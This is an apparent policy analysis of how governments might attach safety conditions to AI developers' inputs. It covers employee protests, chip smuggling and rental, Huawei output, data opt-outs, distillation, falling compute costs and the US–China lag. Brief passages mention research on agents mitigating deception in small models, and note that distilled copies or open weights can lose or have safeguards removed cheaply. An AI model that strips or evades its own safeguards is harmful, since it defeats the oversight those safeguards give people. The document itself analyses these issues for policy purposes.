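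The statement put little direct pressure on employers. Its signatories addressed a government and did not threaten to stop work. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the pause to the hacking incident, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement matters more as evidence that many insiders would accept limits that applied to every company.

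Employees have sometimes changed a policy by threatening to leave. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

The most powerful threat came at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees said they might leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they had an excellent substitute for their employer while OpenAI had none for its staff, the reverse of the bargaining model. But the staff used their leverage to restore a chief executive, defeating the board that was meant to put the company's mission ahead of its profits.

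Other protests have failed. Early in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). OpenAI still reached its own agreement with the Defense Department. An open letter puts very little pressure on an employer unless the people signing it are also prepared to leave.

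Departures can also harm safety, because the most worried people tend to leave first. When OpenAI's two leaders of long-term safety research resigned in May 2024, the company broke up their team. The loss may have hurt OpenAI, but it also removed people who would have pressed for more careful testing. Departing staff also take their knowledge with them. One of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who moved to China was Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models. A condition that drove out a few such people could improve the open-weight substitutes that weaken controls on chips and models.

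### When AI does more of the research

This leverage depends on developers needing people, and they may soon need fewer. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

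People still do better where the goal is harder to define. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings.

For now, automation probably makes a few experienced researchers more valuable and many others easier to replace. A visa condition that denied a company hundreds of ordinary recruits would become less effective, because the company could buy more computing power instead. Denying it a few leading scientists might still hurt, but those are the people other countries would most like to hire.

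Employees face the same decline in leverage. The threat by seven hundred people to quit OpenAI in 2023 had force because nobody else could run its models or train new ones. If AI agents could keep most of that work going for six months, management would have time to hire replacements. Staff who want a binding commitment on testing, or a right to report dangers to an outside body, have a reason to ask soon. A government that controls chips would lose less leverage, since automated researchers also need computing power.

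## How far controls on chips and data are evaded

Control over chips gives a government leverage over a developer only while the developer cannot cheaply replace them. Most of the evidence on replacement comes from China, where buyers have responded to American export controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, buying them through foreign subsidiaries and switching to Chinese ones. A company elsewhere that refused a safety condition could try the same methods.

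### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the best current estimate of smuggling, puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. Analysts convert a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, so one newer chip can count as two or more.

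Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. It first added up the chips alleged to be missing or diverted in every indictment and press investigation from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it on the assumption that investigators and reporters notice about a quarter of what smugglers divert. The result was about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips a dealer sells in a year and got about 700,000.

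The two results are close, but they are not fully independent because both draw on press reports. The detection rate is the least reliable number. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The rate also limits p in the compliance inequality, the chance that the holder catches and punishes a breach. If the authorities notice only a quarter of diverted chips, p cannot be above 25%, even for a rule about physical goods.

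Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, or around 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40% for that share (CNAS, 2025). A ChinaTalk analyst extended the CNAS model to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years.

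Trade statistics are a better check on smuggling because they don't depend on anyone getting caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. That gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, as the chemical weapons inspectors found, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

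Documents that name the chips show much less evasion. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS thinks these findings almost certainly understate the total.

A few large cases dominate the known trade. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to Chinese customers. The indictment did not name the company. This case could account for 141,000 of the 300,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list, although prosecutors explicitly stated in the indictment only that $510 million of servers reached China.

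Another large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Reporters found that it had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the rest went to China. In November 2026, the press reported that the Commerce Department had paused its inquiry into Megaspeed after NVIDIA's chief lawyer contacted the department. The department then added the company to the Entity List on 23 November (Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, December 2026). If the reports are right, the authorities knew of a possible breach and hesitated for months to act on it, which lowers p as much as poor detection does.

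Smuggled chips usually cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, but one broker sold $180 million of servers for $230 million, and another sold about $50 million of servers for $103 million. Most of the legal risk falls on the people who move the chips, because China does not ban the sale of smuggled chips. Smuggling seems to grow when controls tighten. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the United States stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025.

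### Renting chips and buying through subsidiaries

Renting chips abroad avoids the mark-up. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on NVIDIA chips in local data centres and take them home. The Malaysian government said it was looking into the report. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed such rentals, so many were a legal way around the chip controls.

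Nobody has measured well how much computing power Chinese companies rent through the cloud. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets an upper bound by taking the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracting the chips that owners keep for themselves, which leaves about 9 million for rent worldwide. It bases its lower bound on individual deals that journalists have confirmed. Chinese companies rent only part of the 9 million, but if they rented a tenth, they would have 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate for smuggling.

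Renting is also cheap. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, a training run of 10^24 operations on 760 H200s would cost about $2 million. Since 19 November a supplier has needed a licence to provide much more computing than that to a Chinese company, but smaller rentals remain legal. The rule is too new for there to be evidence on evasion.

The law on chip purchases by Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries was unclear for about a year. Since November 2023, American rules have required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is based. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, companies began to ask whether the requirement had lapsed too. Some Chinese firms bought chips through subsidiaries in Singapore,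 Malaysia and elsewhere, believing or assuming that they needed no licence.

On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo circulated in Washington warning that the gap was open. Two days later the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the requirement had applied all along, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Bloomberg then reported that some officials privately disagreed. Under the bureau's reading, sellers could face penalties for past sales. There seems to be no public estimate of how many chips went to subsidiaries.

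This route cost the buyer little more than the normal price and the expense of setting up a company. The episode is as much a warning about drafting as about evasion, because sellers could not tell whether a sale was legal and the government was divided about its own rule. A safety condition that depended on several cross-referenced regulations could fail in the same way, even if nobody smuggled anything.

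Rhodium Group estimates that the United States will have about six times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms can use, including what they smuggle and rent. The gap would be twelvefold if Washington strictly enforced its controls on smuggling and rental and also withdrew its licences for H200 sales. This implies that, without those measures, smuggling, rental and H200 sales would together supply about half of the computing power available to Chinese firms.

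### Chinese chips

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to NVIDIA. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with NVIDIA's 5.9 million. NVIDIA's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output amounts to about 880,000 H100-equivalents and NVIDIA's to 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at under 4% of NVIDIA's, or 6% at the top of the range. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026 cites a lower estimate, that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much as the United States.

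Epoch AI based its estimate on the supply of memory because high-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Half of the estimated 1.5 million chips use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can make in volume. About another third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as all of China produces in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of NVIDIA's.

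Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022. NVIDIA's $40,000 B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, assuming the 950DT is priced at $20,000. But the two chips move data to and from memory equally fast per dollar, which matters more than arithmetic speed for generating a chatbot's answers. Chinese chips are therefore better substitutes for NVIDIA's when running finished models than when training them. Huawei also connects 384 chips into one system to make up for the weakness of each, although its less mature software wastes some of the system's computing power.

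Building large data centres from Chinese chips is possible but slow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Most forecasts to 2030 depend heavily on whether Chinese factories can expand. Rhodium Group expects a 17-fold gap in 2030 if they expand slowly and a 5-fold gap if they expand quickly, assuming strict American enforcement.

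### How much a missing data source costs

Controls on data are far weaker, because a developer can copy openly available text in a country that permits it. Experiments also suggest that developers can easily do without most individual sources. Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained pairs of small language models with 1.5 billion weights, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text without the websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025. The difference on tests of general knowledge was close to zero, but models trained without the major publishers did worse on specialised subjects such as biomedical research.

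General facts appear on thousands of websites, so removing some copies leaves plenty of others, but a finding that appears in only one journal is lost if that journal is removed. The models were tiny by frontier standards, and larger models learn more of the rare facts that only a few sources contain, so a frontier developer could lose more. More owners have probably opted out since then, which could also increase the loss.

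In 2025 the Common Pile project collected eight terabytes of text that is either out of copyright or openly licensed. Its 7-billion-weight models performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which were released in 2023 and trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. A developer restricted to open text can therefore train a useful model, though nobody has shown that such a model could match today's best.

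Withholding a narrow subject from training data can work if the developer cooperates. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion weights. General ability did not suffer, and the models resisted learning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. However, the models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. This supports the filtering rules that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, but a developer that wanted its model to have the knowledge could skip the filter.

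### Synthetic data, distillation and purchases

A developer short of human-written text can use a model to generate training data. In 2024 Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model largely on synthetic data, much of it written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Synthetic data works best in subjects like these, where a program can check many of the answers. Models cannot reliably generate new facts about the world, so synthetic data is a poor substitute for text that contains them.

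In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. Companies often distil their own large models into small, cheap ones, but leading American developers forbid competitors to distil their models. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

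In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models and that this was the core of their development strategy. They also say that distillation greatly shortened development and reduced its cost, but they do not quantify either saving.

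Distillation seems to use little data compared with ordinary training. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges held 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. These tokens are unusually valuable because they show a strong model reasoning through hard problems. But the developer still needs chips for most of the training, so distillation only partly replaces computing power.

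Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the performance of Chinese models. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* points out that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025, and argues that a steady cycle of distillation explains this better than independent invention does. The argument is weak, because Chinese developers would also stay a steady distance behind if they copied published methods or waited longer for enough chips. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, Fortune, 2026) reports analysts' view that distillation is not the only explanation and that Chinese laboratories have also become more efficient.

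Distillation is a particular problem for safety conditions because the copy may gain the original model's abilities without its safeguards. The original's developer can do little once the copy exists, and its main defence is to find and close suspicious accounts, which makes copying slower and more expensive.

Some training material is for sale. A joint investigation by two US House committees found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also count purchased reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises and is scored on, among the American contributions to Chinese models. Chip export rules do not cover these sales. A government could require licences for them, but a refused buyer could turn to suppliers in other countries or write the tasks itself.

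### Falling costs and fixed thresholds

Any rule that applies above a fixed amount of computing power covers less over time, because developers learn to do more with the same chips. Roodman and Bye measured one part of this trend in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026). They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, another model did it for 0.04 cents.

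The cost of reaching a given score fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. The decline was about 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other researchers, using different methods, have found declines of about 3-fold to 24-fold a year on two mathematics tests, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). The paper also shows that the newest models have become more expensive to run. Some of the decline may reflect companies selling below cost to win customers.

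These are the costs of using a model, not training one, so they do not directly show how fast a training threshold goes out of date. They matter more for synthetic data and distillation. At the prices above, a million answers of that quality would have cost $300,000 in January 2025 and $400 in mid-2026.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls about threefold each year. A Chinese company that rents 760 H200s, the most that the November rule allows without a licence, would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations. At that rate of progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in four months if the company started a year later, and in about six weeks if it started two years later. To keep the rule equally strict, the bureau would have to cut the threshold to about 250 chips after one year and about 85 after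 two.

American developers benefit from the same progress, so a fixed threshold can still keep a rival behind, which is enough if the aim is to preserve a lead. But a safety rule is usually meant to catch any model that could, for example, help someone build a weapon, and the computing power needed for such a model falls every year, however far ahead the leaders are.

### How far behind the controls keep China

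Most estimates of the gap between the best Chinese and American models fall between five and nine months. Brookings puts it at several months or more, and the America First Policy Institute at seven months. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, that the gap could reach nine months, and linked this to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The House committees think the old assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in areas such as cybersecurity. In September an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release.

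None of these sources estimates how many months of the gap are due to chips. Brookings blames both American export controls and a shortage of money. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, so Chinese companies would probably have fewer chips than American ones even without controls. Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls and less distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028, but it competes with the companies these measures would hurt.

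A rough calculation suggests that China's shortage of chips matters less than the size of the gap implies. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10%, or a seventh as much, to China, including China's own chips. If the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, that gap alone should put China about 21 months behind. The observed lag is less than half of that. Rental, distillation and published research probably explain part of the discrepancy, and Chinese companies may also devote a larger share of their chips to training rather than to serving customers.

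Even so, a delay can be useful. Defenders had about five months between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model to find and fix the flaws that such models exploit. A delay also costs the slower developer money. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though low prices and free models explain some of the gap. These benefits may be enough to justify using the controls to enforce security demands.

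Delaying a company's model improves safety only if the prospect of delay persuades the company to accept safety tests. A company that skips the tests and releases its model seven months late has still released an untested model, and once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing power.

tilmanr and Schaeffer add that the present lag says little about what would happen if American developers slowed down, for instance to test more carefully. If Chinese progress depends heavily on smuggled American chips and distilled American models, it would slow down too. If it comes mostly from Chinese chips, researchers and data, Chinese developers would keep going and catch up. A government that holds its own developers to strict safety terms therefore has a reason to close the routes that its rivals use, whatever it demands from foreign buyers.

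### What the substitutes are worth

These measurements give rough values for S, the value of the best substitute in the bargaining model. The company in the earlier example earns $10 billion from foreign chips and would pay $0.3 billion to comply. Suppose the chips cost it $3 billion at normal prices and each route could supply as many as it needs.

| Route after losing legal supply | Extra cost | Value of the substitute | Chance of losing access that would make the company comply |
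| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renting abroad at 5% above the normal cost | $0.15 billion | $9.85 billion | None is high enough |
| Smuggling at 1.5 times the price | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion | Above 20% |
| Smuggling at twice the price | $3 billion | $7 billion | Above 10% |
| Chinese chips at 3.4 times the cost | $7.2 billion | $2.8 billion | Above about 4% |

The company will choose the cheapest route still open, so a crackdown on smuggling has no effect on its decision while it can rent freely. Once rental is closed, the same crackdown can raise the cost of refusing the terms from $1.5 billion to $7.2 billion. This is the strongest argument for using the November rule as a basis for safety conditions, although the bureau wrote the rule for another purpose.

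The table overstates how useful the substitutes are to the largest developers. Smugglers brought in about 480,000 H100-equivalents for the whole of China in 2025, and Huawei's total output in 2026 is less than twice that. No single developer could get enough from either source to keep up with well-supplied rivals in frontier training. A company that needs only a few thousand chips could get them, and it would also be the hardest to notice.

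A rough ranking of inputs, from the easiest to evade to the hardest, would be:

| Input | Usual way round a control | Cost to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openly published text | Copying it where the law allows | Very low |
| Outputs of leading models | Distillation, or synthetic data from its own model | Low, but providers can close accounts |
| Computing power for modest training runs | Renting below the licence threshold | Close to the market price |
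| Researchers | Hiring in another country | Moderate, and higher for a few leading scientists |
| Thousands of advanced chips | Smuggling | 1.5 to 2 times the normal price |
| Chips for frontier training | Smuggled and Chinese chips together | Very high, with too few available |
| Private records that stay on the owner's computers | Collecting new ones | Years of work |
| High-bandwidth memory and EUV machines | Stockpiles and smuggling for memory, nothing yet for the machines | No adequate substitute this decade |

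The order in the middle is debatable. Private records could be easier or harder to replace than frontier chips, depending on the subject, and where rented computing power ranks depends on how strictly the bureau enforces a rule that is less than three weeks old.

Governments have the most power to deny supply of the inputs at the bottom of the table, but these inputs, like ASML's machines, are the furthest from the developers whose conduct matters. Safety terms would be much easier to attach to rented computing power than to those machines, if governments could first make the computing power as hard to replace.
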